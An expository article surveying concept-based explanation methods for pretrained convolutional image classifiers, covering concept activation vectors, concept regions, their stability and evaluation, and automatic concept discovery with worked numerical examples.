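# Concept-level explanations of pre-trained convolutional networks, for single images and whole models, and how they are evaluated

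## What a concept-level explanation is

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "zebra". A concept-level explanation accounts for that label in terms of features a person could recognise and name. For example, the program might have returned "zebra" largely because of the stripes and hardly at all because of the grass. Such explanations are useful in practice because a classifier that relies on the background to get its labels right will fail when the background changes, and high accuracy on familiar pictures does not rule this out. The zebra example comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced one of the best-known methods of this kind. Later authors have repeatedly reused the example.

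### From pixels to class scores

Most of these methods were developed for convolutional networks. The input to such a network is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of kernels, which are small grids of weights, often three by three. The layer slides each kernel across the image. At every position, it multiplies each weight by the number underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. The results for each kernel form a new grid, called a feature map, with large values where the image matches the kernel's pattern. A layer with 64 kernels produces a stack of 64 feature maps, or channels. The function max(0, x) then turns negative values into zero, and pooling layers shrink the maps. The next convolutional layer takes the whole stack as input and repeats the procedure.

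Training sets a network's weights through many small adjustments that reduce the error on labelled images. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) describes how early layers usually come to detect edges, while later ones respond to things as complex as car headlights.

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for an image. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last convolutional layer turns a standard photograph into 2,048 feature maps, or channels, of seven by seven positions each. A single map shows where in the picture one pattern occurs. The 2,048 values at a single position form a vector that describes one part of the picture. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, base their whole analysis on these vectors because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Information about stripes, for example, may be spread over hundreds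 of channels rather than confined to one, so most methods represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations, called a concept activation vector.

The last part of the network combines the activations into one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network has three classes and gives a photograph logits of 9 for "zebra", 6 for "horse" and 2 for "taxi". The probabilities are then about 95, 5 and 0.1 per cent. Many explanation methods use the logit rather than the probability, because the probability of "zebra" also changes whenever the logit of "horse" changes.

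The gradient of a logit is a list of numbers, one for each input number, that measure how fast the logit rises when that input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the zebra logit by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is 2. The gradient can be taken with respect to the pixels or the activations of any layer. In both cases it holds only very close to the given image, because the network is not linear.

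### What a heatmap leaves out

Heatmaps, also called saliency or attribution maps, predate concept-level explanations and are still the most common way to explain a classifier's output. The simplest kind computes the gradient of the class logit with respect to each pixel and shows large values as bright. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the feature maps of one layer. It averages the logit's gradient over each map to get that map's weight, then sums the weighted maps. Other methods cover parts of the image and record how far the score falls. All of these methods produce a coloured overlay on the image.

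A heatmap that highlights a zebra's flank does not show which feature of the flank the network used. Viewers will think of the stripes, but the flank also contains black-and-white contrast, short hair and part of the outline of a horse-like body. A sharper map would not separate these features, because they share the same pixels.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that estimated the age group of three people. The heatmaps for the three faces were nearly identical, all highlighting the region of the eyes, but a concept-level analysis found that the network had used different features for each person. For the child, these were large irises and round eyes; for the young adult, the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows; and for the oldest person, heavy wrinkles around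 the eyes, together with a large nose.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, distinguish where a model looks from what it sees. The terms are metaphorical, but the distinction is sound and has measurable consequences. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which fifty people studied heatmaps for two networks. One network relied on the object in the picture, the other on a caption printed in it. Only 52 per cent of the participants could tell which was which, about the rate expected from guessing. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, call joining the "where" to the "what" a central open challenge.

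### Concepts, and explanations made afterwards

The word "concept" has no settled definition in this literature. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, found several in use, including a notion that natural language can describe, a meaningful region of an image, and a high-level feature that matters for the model's decision. "Striped" meets the first definition whether or not any network uses stripes, while the third requires that the model use the feature. It seems better to separate what a concept is from whether a network uses it. Here a concept is either a feature a person could recognise and name, or a pattern the network has learned that somebody offers as such a feature. In both cases, whether the network relies on it remains an open question.

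Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, lists a wide range of concepts: properties of a whole scene ("rainy"), objects, parts of objects such as a head or a leg, and attributes of objects (material, colour and texture, e.g. "striped"). Researchers are most interested in concepts that are not among the network's labels. For example, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has an output for "zebra" but none for "striped".

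A post hoc explanation is made for a network that is already trained and leaves the network unchanged; *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the term similarly. Concepts can instead be built into the network, so that every prediction has to pass through them. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, think that this removes the need to check the explanation against the model, but often lowers performance. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, cite work in which built-in concepts also misrepresented the model. Post hoc explanations do need to be checked, because the network computes its answer without them and they can misdescribe how it did so.

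### One image or a whole class

A local explanation covers one prediction on one image, while a global explanation describes how a model treats a whole class or behaves in general. Heatmaps are inherently local. Kim and colleagues illustrate this limitation with two pictures of cats, where the ears are brighter in one heatmap than in the other. Two heatmaps can't show how much ears matter for the class "cat" in general, so someone who wants to know has to go through many more by hand.

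A global explanation is not always better than an explanation of a single image, because it can be accurate about a class and wrong about one of its members. Suppose that "striped" contributes 0.4 to the zebra score in each of 199 photographs and nothing in one more, where the animal stands in deep shade and the network relied on its outline. The average over all 200 is 0.398, and a reader given only that average could not tell that the shaded zebra was an exception.

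Averages over many images are especially misleading for misclassified images, which are exceptions by definition and are usually the ones somebody is trying to explain. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) examined a photograph of an ox that a network had labelled "dalmatian", and estimated that the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. An average over ordinary pictures of oxen would have described what usually leads to "ox", and would have been wrong about this picture. But the single picture could not show whether the network generally relied on spots, so the paper also averaged over 200 images. "Spotted" scored high for the dalmatian class there too, which suggested that the error on the ox came from a general shortcut.

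### The four steps

Methods differ greatly in detail, but most can be broken down into the same few operations. The example below uses a zebra photograph $x$, the concept $c$ = "striped" and the class $k$ = "zebra".

1. *Represent* the concept. Find something inside the network that stands for "striped", typically a direction $v_c$ in the activations of one layer.
2. *Score* it for one prediction. Compute a number $a_{c,k}(x)$ that estimates how much "striped" mattered to the zebra logit of this photograph.
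3. *Locate* it. Produce a map $M_c(x)$ of the parts of the photograph where the network's activations match "striped".
4. *Aggregate* the scores. Combine them over many zebra photographs into one figure for the class, most simply the average $\frac{1}{N}\sum_x a_{c,k}(x)$.

Elisha and colleagues describe their problem in a similar way, and De Santis and colleagues list the last three as separate requirements. Not every method has all of them. The original method of Kim and colleagues represents a concept, measures the network's sensitivity to it in each image and summarizes the results for the class. It does not locate the concept, so a user cannot check whether a high score for "striped" came from the animal or from a fence behind it. The order can also vary. Both *Visual-TCAV* and *ConEx* produce the map first and use it as a mask when they compute the score.

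The steps are kept apart because each can fail by itself, and an error in one can affect the steps after it. If the example pictures for "striped" all happen to be black and white, the direction from the first step may stand for "black and white". The score, map and average will then be labelled "striped" but describe the wrong concept, even if they are computed correctly. Locating a concept also relies on each position in a feature map corresponding to a region of the photograph. This is true of convolutional networks but largely untrue of vision transformers, a newer type of network that mixes information from all over the image, so Elisha and colleagues restrict their maps to convolutional networks.

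### Faithful, understandable, useful

An explanation can be good in several distinct ways. Faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. *FACE* (2025) describes a faithful explanation as one whose highlighted concepts are the ones the model uses. Understandability is how well people can recognise the concepts and tell them apart. Usefulness is how much the explanation helps people do something, such as predict the model's output or find its errors.

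Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) describe two extremes of explanation in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. A complete list of a network's parameters is entirely faithful, because it is the model, but no human can understand it. A simple rule is easy to understand but may mislead.

An explanation can be understandable and faithful without being useful, because usefulness depends on the task. For example, a network might output "zebra" whenever an image contains dry savannah grass. The explanation "because of the stripes" is easy to understand but false, while "because of the grass" is both understandable and faithful. The grass explanation is of little use to someone who has to predict the network's output on a hundred photographs all taken on the savannah, because every photograph contains the grass. It is very useful to someone deciding whether to use the network in a zoo.

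Colin and colleagues showed this in a study of heatmaps with 1,150 people. Participants studied images and the model's outputs, some with heatmaps and some without, then predicted the model's outputs on new images. The researchers divided the accuracy of those who had seen heatmaps by the accuracy of those who had not, so a value above 1 means the heatmaps helped. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 for a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, but 0.90 on a set of ImageNet pictures, half of them misclassified. This difference makes sense because, in the husky task, highlighting the location of the snow is enough to show what the network relied on. None of the faithfulness metrics they tried predicted when a heatmap would help. A better predictor was how hard people found it to say *what* a heatmap was highlighting. Fel and colleagues later tested concept explanations with the same protocol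 and reported a significant improvement in two of the three scenarios.

In practice, an explanation can also be understandable without being faithful. Kumar and Ahuja tested how well a simple linear function could compute a model's outputs from its concept explanation alone. By this measure, many visually compelling explanations were not faithful.

### No record to check against

We can check a classifier by counting how often its outputs match the labels people gave the test images, but no such labels exist for explanations. The training data pair each photograph with the word "zebra" and don't specify which feature should connect them. Training adjusts millions of weights until the labels come out right, and any feature that separates zebras from everything else will do, whether it is the stripes, the grass, or a texture that has no name. We can inspect the weights, but they only record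 arithmetic, and an explanation has to establish whether a given part of that arithmetic amounts to "using stripes".

Human annotations of a photograph record what is in it, such as legs and heads, but not which concepts a network uses to process it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found concepts in their networks that a standard set of annotated parts did not cover, such as a ship's mast, or covered at the wrong level of detail, such as the blaze on a dog's face. A method that correctly identifies these concepts therefore loses marks when it is scored against those annotations.

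Plausibility is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. Fel and colleagues describe a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network labelled "shovel". Their method traced the label to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", which people wear to shovel snow. This explanation may well be correct, but people named the concepts by looking at image patches the method had grouped together, and it is easy to find a good story for a few patches. Fel and colleagues warn in the same paper that concepts that make sense to people are not necessarily the ones a model uses.

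Researchers therefore use substitutes for the missing record. They train small networks whose reasoning they have set in advance, remove concepts and measure how much the output degrades, or ask people to predict what the model will do. These tests measure different things, and for a long time few researchers compared them. Kumar and Ahuja reviewed seven methods that discover concepts automatically and found that each had its own faithfulness measure, so their results could not be compared.

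## Representing a chosen concept as a direction

Kim and colleagues let the user define a concept for which the network has no output, such as "striped", by collecting photographs of striped things. The method then looks for the direction in which the network's activations for these photographs differ from its activations for ordinary ones. The concept can be anything that pictures can show, even if it appears nowhere in the network's labels or training data.

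### From example pictures to a vector

The method takes two sets of pictures, one showing the concept and one selected at random for comparison. The concept set can be small. In some experiments, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from a search engine. The user picks a layer, runs both sets through the network up to that layer, and writes each picture's activations as one long list of numbers. For the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the list has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 entries, so each picture becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions.

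A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of points. If $f(x)$ is the list of activations for picture $x$, the classifier computes

$$w \cdot f(x) + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per activation and $b$ is a constant. A positive result means "striped" and a negative one means "random". The points where the result is exactly zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The weights $w$ form a vector at right angles to this boundary that points to the concept's side. Scaled to length one, this is the concept activation vector $v_c$.

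The procedure returns a vector even for two random sets of pictures, so users need to check that a vector is meaningful. One check is the classifier's accuracy on pictures it has not seen. If it does no better than guessing, the layer doesn't hold the concept in a form that a linear classifier can read. Kim and colleagues also sorted pictures by how closely their activations aligned with a vector, which can expose biases in the example pictures used to create it. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits in the example pictures.

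Both checks test only what information the layer contains. The concept sensitivity is meant to test whether the rest of the network uses that information, by measuring how the class logit changes with a small step along $v_c$.

### Subtracting one average from another

There is a simpler way to get a direction, which needs no classifier. Average the activations of the $n$ concept pictures $x_i$, average those of the $N$ random pictures $z_j$, and subtract:

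$$v_c \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(z_j).$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Two striped pictures give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two random pictures give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3, −1). The dot product of this direction with each picture's activations is 8 and 14 for the striped pictures and 2 and 0 for the random ones, so the direction separates the two groups well.

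The usual classifier in this literature is the support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. Here it would return (1, 0), because the nearest points of the two sets, (3, 1) and (1, 1), differ only in the first activation. This direction is about 18 degrees from the difference of means, whose −1 comes entirely from the one random picture with an activation of 3. With only four pictures, neither direction is very reliable.

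Even with more pictures, the two methods can give different directions. The difference of means describes how concept pictures differ from others on average. A classifier's weights are chosen to separate the two sets as well as possible, which may involve activations unrelated to the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) calls these unrelated signals distractors.

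A small example shows how a distractor affects the weights. Suppose stripes raise the first activation by 2 and don't change the second, while bright light, the distractor, raises both by 4. The activations are then (2, 0) for a dim striped picture, (6, 4) for a bright striped one, (0, 0) for a dim plain one and (4, 4) for a bright plain one. The first activation alone doesn't separate striped from plain, because it is higher for the bright plain picture than for the dim striped one. But if we subtract the second activation from the first, both striped pictures score 2 and both plain ones score 0. The SVM therefore returns the direction (1, −1), although stripes have no effect on the second activation. The difference of means is (4, 2) − (2, 2) = (2, 0), which correctly matches the effect of stripes.

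The vector (1, −1) is better for detecting stripes, but it wrongly describes how stripes change the activations. A step along it would also change the class logit through the second activation.

Pahde and colleagues tested this in real networks by inserting concepts artificially, such as a timestamp printed over photographs of skin lesions. Subtracting the original picture's activations from those of the altered one gives the timestamp's true effect on that picture. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the difference of means aligned better with the true direction than the SVM's vector did in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets, although the SVM separated the pictures better. This measure somewhat favours averages because it is also a difference between activations with and without the concept, but that difference is what a user wants the vector to capture.

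The choice can matter a great deal. Pahde and colleagues retrained VGG16 to stop responding to the timestamp's direction, then measured the share of a heatmap's total relevance that fell on the timestamp. It was 0.62 before the correction, 0.55 after a correction with the SVM's vector and 0.26 after one with the difference of means. In ResNet-18, however, the share started at 0.30 and hardly changed with either vector.

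Speed is another reason for the change of method. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) takes the vector from the average of all the pictures to the average of the concept pictures. This gives the same direction as the formula above. In the worked example, the vector is (4, 1) − (2.5, 1.5) = (1.5, −0.5). For ResNet-50, FastCAV took 1.1 seconds per vector on average and the SVM took 135, with about the same accuracy (0.89 and 0.87).

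Schmalwasser and colleagues also showed that the two methods agree exactly under assumptions they call strong. The activations of both sets must follow normal distributions that spread equally in every direction, and there must be so many more dimensions than pictures that nearly every picture helps determine the SVM's boundary. The bright-light example violates the equal-spread assumption because light stretches both sets along the diagonal.

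They also compared vectors for the same concept across 30 random sets, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In ResNet-50, the average was 0.82 for the difference of means and 0.40 for the SVM. The difference of means was stable partly because the concept pictures stayed the same and only the average of the random pictures changed. Some of the SVM's instability came from randomness in its training.

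Recent methods have largely adopted the difference of means. *Visual-TCAV* uses it, and so do Elisha and colleagues, who cite earlier evidence that it withstands perturbations better than a classifier. Elisha and colleagues also replace the random pictures with pictures of other concepts, so their vector for "striped" represents how striped pictures differ from pictures of those concepts. Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier when the task is only to detect whether a picture contains the concept.

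### Concepts that occupy a region

Both methods assume that a straight boundary can separate the concept pictures from the others. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that training a network does not guarantee this. Their example is a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows, which has to tell the four animals apart but has no label that groups the striped ones together.

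Suppose the four animals lie at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the network can tell all four animals apart. But no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows. Both pairs average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction.

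Crabbé and van der Schaar represent the concept as a region instead. They measure closeness with a kernel, a function $\kappa(h, h')$ that is large when two points are close together, and define the concept density at a point $h$ as

$$\rho_c(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(h, f(x_i)) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \kappa(h, f(z_j)),$$

where the $x_i$ show the concept and the $z_j$ do not. The density is positive where concept pictures are the more common neighbours. With the kernel $e^{-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}$ and one picture per corner, it is about 0.48 at the tiger and zebra corners and −0.48 at the other two. In practice, they train an SVM with such a kernel, which can draw a curved boundary, and call everything on the concept's side the concept activation region.

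Regions classified new examples substantially more accurately than vectors in networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, especially in the later layers. The comparison used 200 pictures or recordings with each concept and 200 without. The larger advantage in later layers fits the geometry, because those layers tend to have fewer dimensions, which makes points harder to separate with a flat boundary.

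A region has no single direction, so there is no obvious way to measure how the logit changes along it. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead measure the share of a class's pictures that fall inside the region. For the birds, this share had a correlation of 0.86 with the proportion of pictures in which human annotators had marked the concept, compared with 0.52 for the TCAV score, which counts how often the concept sensitivity is positive. They take this as evidence of better explanations, but it seems to me to show only that regions are a good way to detect which concepts are present. If every zebra photograph contains grass, the region for "grass" will contain every zebra photograph, whether or not the zebra logit depends on grass.

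Representing a concept as a region still requires a boundary between it and everything else, but Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, found that concepts often overlap. They computed a separate vector for each picture by weighting the layer's feature maps so that their sum reproduced the concept's outline, then studied the resulting cloud of vectors. In one object detector, the clouds for "car", "bus" and "truck" overlapped. A cloud can also contain distinct groups, such as near cars and distant cars, and a single vector trained on as few as 50 to 100 pictures already averages out the smaller groups.

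### Layers, related concepts and position

The vector may not represent what its label suggests, even when a flat boundary separates the pictures well. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined three ways this happens. Many of their experiments used Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures in which they controlled the colour, shape, texture and position of every object, so they knew which features defined each class.

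They began with the choice of layer. Let $g$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a$ of one layer into those of a later one. Vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ from the two layers have the same effect on the network only if

$$g(a + v_1) = g(a) + v_2$$

for every picture. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this requires $g$ to be a linear function plus a function that repeats itself with period $v_1$, which is very unlikely in a trained network. They then measured the gap between the two sides for "striped" in a ResNet-50. Even a second vector that they had optimised to close the gap left some of it open. The ordinary vectors for "striped" did worse than this but better than random ones, so vectors from different layers are related without being interchangeable.

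Nicolson and colleagues found that, in one Elements network, the vector for "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Classifiers could nevertheless identify shapes from every layer with over 93 per cent accuracy. For 14 per cent of the concept-class pairs tested in ResNet-50, the influence in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign to that in the rest. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors for several layers, which at least reveals such contradictions.

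They next tested concepts that occur together, training networks on three versions of Elements: one where colour and shape were independent, one where only triangles could be red, and one where every triangle was red and nothing else was. The cosine similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" rose with each version, and in the last it was nearly as high as that between two vectors for the same concept. Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity, so a vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

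This overlap can also affect explanations. In the version where only triangles could be red, the concept "red" appeared to matter for the class "striped triangles", which by definition depends only on texture and shape. Because the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use colour and that the overlap between the vectors produced a misleading score. I find this plausible but not conclusive, because red was a reliable sign of a triangle in that dataset and the network could have used it as extra evidence without making any mistakes.

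The position of a concept in the example pictures affects its vector because the list of activations has a separate entry for every place in the picture. If the striped objects are always on the left, the classifier gains nothing by giving weight to activations on the right. Nicolson and colleagues showed this by folding the vector back into the layer's original shape and computing its length at each position. When the example pictures had stripes anywhere, the average lengths were roughly even across the picture. When the stripes were only on the left, the average lengths were close to zero on the right. Such a vector means "striped on the left", and it can be used to test whether a network is sensitive to position. On a class that they had defined as "striped triangles on the left", vectors for left-hand stripes showed a clear positive influence and those for right-hand stripes often showed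 none, so the network had learned that position mattered.

### The pictures that define the concept

Researchers rarely collect their own examples, and most take them from Broden, which combines several datasets with labels for over a thousand objects, parts, colours, textures and scenes. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They computed vectors for 32 concepts in a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields, once with pictures from ADE20k and once with pictures from Pascal, both of which are part of Broden.

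The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, close to the near-zero similarity that two random directions typically have in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The similarity was slightly negative for "rock" (−0.024), and even for "ceiling" it was only 0.267. Each vector detected its concept well within its own dataset, so poor classifiers don't explain the low similarity.

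Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets differ too much in what they contain. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's pictures and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. Using classifiers may also cause some of the disagreement, since Schmalwasser and colleagues later found that SVM vectors can differ considerably even when the concept pictures are identical. The comparison would be worth repeating with differences of means. For now, it is probably best to follow Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice and choose example pictures that resemble the network's training data.

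They also raised the problem that a concept may be harder to recognise than the class it is used to explain. An explanation of "bedroom" in terms of "bed" assumes that the network recognises the bed and infers the bedroom from it. If so, beds should be easier to recognise than bedrooms. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's activations and scored them by average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept rank above pictures without it. They adjusted the scores to what they would be if all concepts and classes were equally rare.

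The median score was 7.6 per cent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. For a dataset of birds, it was 2.3 per cent for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9 per cent for species. One method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3 per cent, with concepts that were all harder to recognise: "toilet" (39.9), "shower" (18.8), "countertop" (12.6), "bathtub" (11.1) and "screen door" (9.6).

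The comparison is uneven because a whole network was trained on the scene classes, while only a linear classifier on the trained network's activations was fitted to the concepts. A network might also combine traces of a bathtub too faint for reliable detection with other evidence to predict "bathroom". Even so, an explanation that relies on a vector for "bathtub" needs that vector to detect bathtubs, and a score of 11.1 per cent gives little reason to think it does. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

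### How many random pictures are enough

In the worked example, the −1 in the direction (3, −1) came from a single random picture. If that picture had been (1, 1) instead of (1, 3), the direction would have been (3, 0). With 100 random pictures, the same swap would have moved their average by only 0.02. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) works out how quickly this chance variation shrinks as the number of random pictures grows.

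They define the variability of a vector as the sum of the variances of its entries across different draws of random pictures. For the difference of means the result is easy to derive. The concept pictures stay fixed, so only the average of the $N$ random pictures varies, and the variance of an average of $N$ independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by $N$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(v_c) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N},$$

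where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)$ is the sum of the variances of the activations over random pictures. Ten times as many random pictures mean a tenth of the variance.

The main theorem extends this to logistic regression, another common linear classifier. Let $\beta_N$ be its weights after training with $N$ random pictures. As $N$ grows,

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

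so the weights settle around a fixed vector $\beta_\infty$ with normally distributed errors, and with one further technical condition their variance falls as $1/N$. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The random pictures surround the average of the concept pictures, so that some lie beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's constant term shrinks at the right rate to compensate for the growing surplus of random pictures.
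- The weights converge to some fixed vector as $N$ grows.
- Extreme activations are sufficiently rare, which is true whenever activations have an upper limit.

The theorem depends heavily on the third assumption, that a stable vector exists, and describes how fast the classifier approaches that vector. Wenkmann and Garreau checked all four assumptions empirically and proved similar results for SVMs.

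To test the prediction, they computed vectors for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in two layers of a ResNet-50, with $N$ between 10 and 300. For each value of $N$ they drew 50 random sets, measured the variability of the 50 vectors, and repeated this ten times. They then fitted the curve $a/N + b$ to the results. If the variance falls purely as $1/N$, $b$ should be zero. The table shows their fits for the earlier layer and the variability each curve implies at $N = 10$ and $N = 300$.

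| Method | $a$ | $b$ | At $N = 10$ | At $N = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24 | 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71 | 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Linear classifier with the SVM's loss | 3.01 | 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The difference of means follows the prediction closely. Logistic regression improves about sevenfold, whereas a pure $1/N$ law would give a factor of 30, and the classifier with the SVM's loss soon stops improving. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the decay as approximately $1/N$ for every method, which overstates the improvement for this last classifier. It probably stops improving because its training is itself random, and extra pictures do not remove that randomness. For anyone who needs a stable vector, they recommend the difference of means with as many random pictures as is practical.

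### What more pictures cannot repair

Random pictures are easy to collect, but the theorem holds the concept pictures fixed, so it does not cover how the vector would change with another set of striped photographs. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats both sets as random and finds the same $1/N$ decay when both grow. More concept pictures would therefore reduce this variation too, but they are scarce. Broden, for example, has about 50 for a typical concept.

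Larger samples do not correct a bias that all the example pictures share. If the striped examples are all black and white, adding more random photographs only makes the estimate of the biased direction more precise.

The choice of comparison pictures has a similar effect. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, showed that a vector can depend strongly on which pictures stand for "not the concept", and that someone can attack the method by manipulating this set. There is often no obviously right choice. Nicolson and colleagues faced this problem with a network for detecting melanoma, where the concepts were clinical signs such as irregular streaks. Their concept classifiers reached only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy with random skin pictures for comparison, and 60 to 75 per cent with pictures that doctors had labelled as free of the sign. But a vector that contrasts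 irregular streaks with no streaks may simply stand for streaks, so a doctor who wants to know whether the network detects the irregularity would need a comparison with regular streaks.

Other problems lie in the network. If it places tigers and zebras at opposite corners of a square, a larger sample only brings their average closer to the centre. If it was trained only on red triangles, nothing in its training required it to represent "red" and "triangle" separately, and new example pictures may not separate them. Even a stable vector can give an unstable TCAV score, because the score depends only on whether each sensitivity is above or below zero.

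## Discovering concepts without labels

A user who tests concepts from a list learns nothing about the concepts missing from it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, found that the most important concept for the ImageNet class "basketball" in the network they examined was the players' jerseys. They looked through 50 of the training photographs, and 48 contained a jersey. A user who didn't suspect this shortcut would probably collect pictures of balls, hoops and courts instead of jerseys.

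One could test an unlimited number of concepts, and in some fields it isn't clear which ones to consider. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) adds that concepts suggested by people may encode confirmation bias. The alternative is to search the activations for recurring patterns and name them afterwards.

### One equation, several constraints

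The search starts with many pieces of images. Depending on the method, a piece is a segment, a square crop or a single position in the feature maps. Each piece gives a list of $p$ activations, and $n$ pieces give a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main discovery methods all approximate this matrix by a product of two smaller ones:

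$$A \approx UV^\top, \qquad \min_{U,V}\ \lVert A - UV^\top\rVert_F^2,$$

where the second expression is the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Each of the $r$ columns of $V$ is a concept direction, and the entry $U_{ij}$ is the strength of concept $j$ in piece $i$. Together the directions form a dictionary. The methods differ in what they allow $U$ and $V$ to contain:

- In k-means clustering, each row of $U$ has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, so every piece belongs to exactly one concept.
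- In principal component analysis (PCA), the directions are at right angles to each other and strengths can be negative.
- In non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), no entry of $U$ or $V$ can be negative, so concepts can only add to each other.
- In a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network computes $U$ from $A$, and only a few strengths in each row can differ from zero.

What counts as a concept depends on these constraints. Suppose a layer has two activations, and three pieces of zebra photographs give (3, 1) for stripes, (0, 2) for grass and (3, 3) for both. With two clusters, k-means groups the first and third pieces because they are closest, and describes both by their average, (3, 2). This description doesn't show that the third piece also contains grass.

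PCA subtracts the average of the three pieces, (2, 2), and then finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). These reproduce the data exactly, but the grass piece gets a strength of −2 on the first direction and 0 on the second, and a negative amount of a concept is hard to interpret. NMF can return (3, 1) for stripes and (0, 2) for grass, which makes the third piece the sum of the two. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) also satisfy NMF's constraints and fit exactly, and with them the stripes piece would contain some of the second concept. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF may have several solutions, though their own results varied little between runs.

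The 2023 comparison measured these differences on real activations. The results below are for the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. Instability is how much the directions change when the method runs on a different subset of the pictures.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of strengths that are zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
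| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

PCA loses the least information but represents every piece as a mixture of all the concepts, and its directions are unstable. It can also miss a concept that never varies. If every picture of a dog shows the head, for example, the head adds nothing to the variance that PCA captures. NMF is nearly as accurate as PCA and much more stable, which helps explain why several later methods adopted it.

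### Clustering image segments

Ghorbani and colleagues' method, automated concept-based explanation (ACE), handles one class at a time. It cuts each of 50 photographs of the class into 15, 50 and then 80 segments, so that whole objects, their parts and fine textures can each appear as a single segment. ACE resizes each of the roughly 7,250 segments to the network's input size, fills the rest of the frame with grey, and records the activations in a late layer.

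The method then sorts the segments into 25 clusters with k-means and keeps the 40 segments nearest to each centre. It drops clusters that have few members or come from only a few photographs, such as one formed by an unusual patch of grass in a single picture. Each remaining cluster is a concept, and its segments serve as the example pictures that a user would otherwise have to collect.

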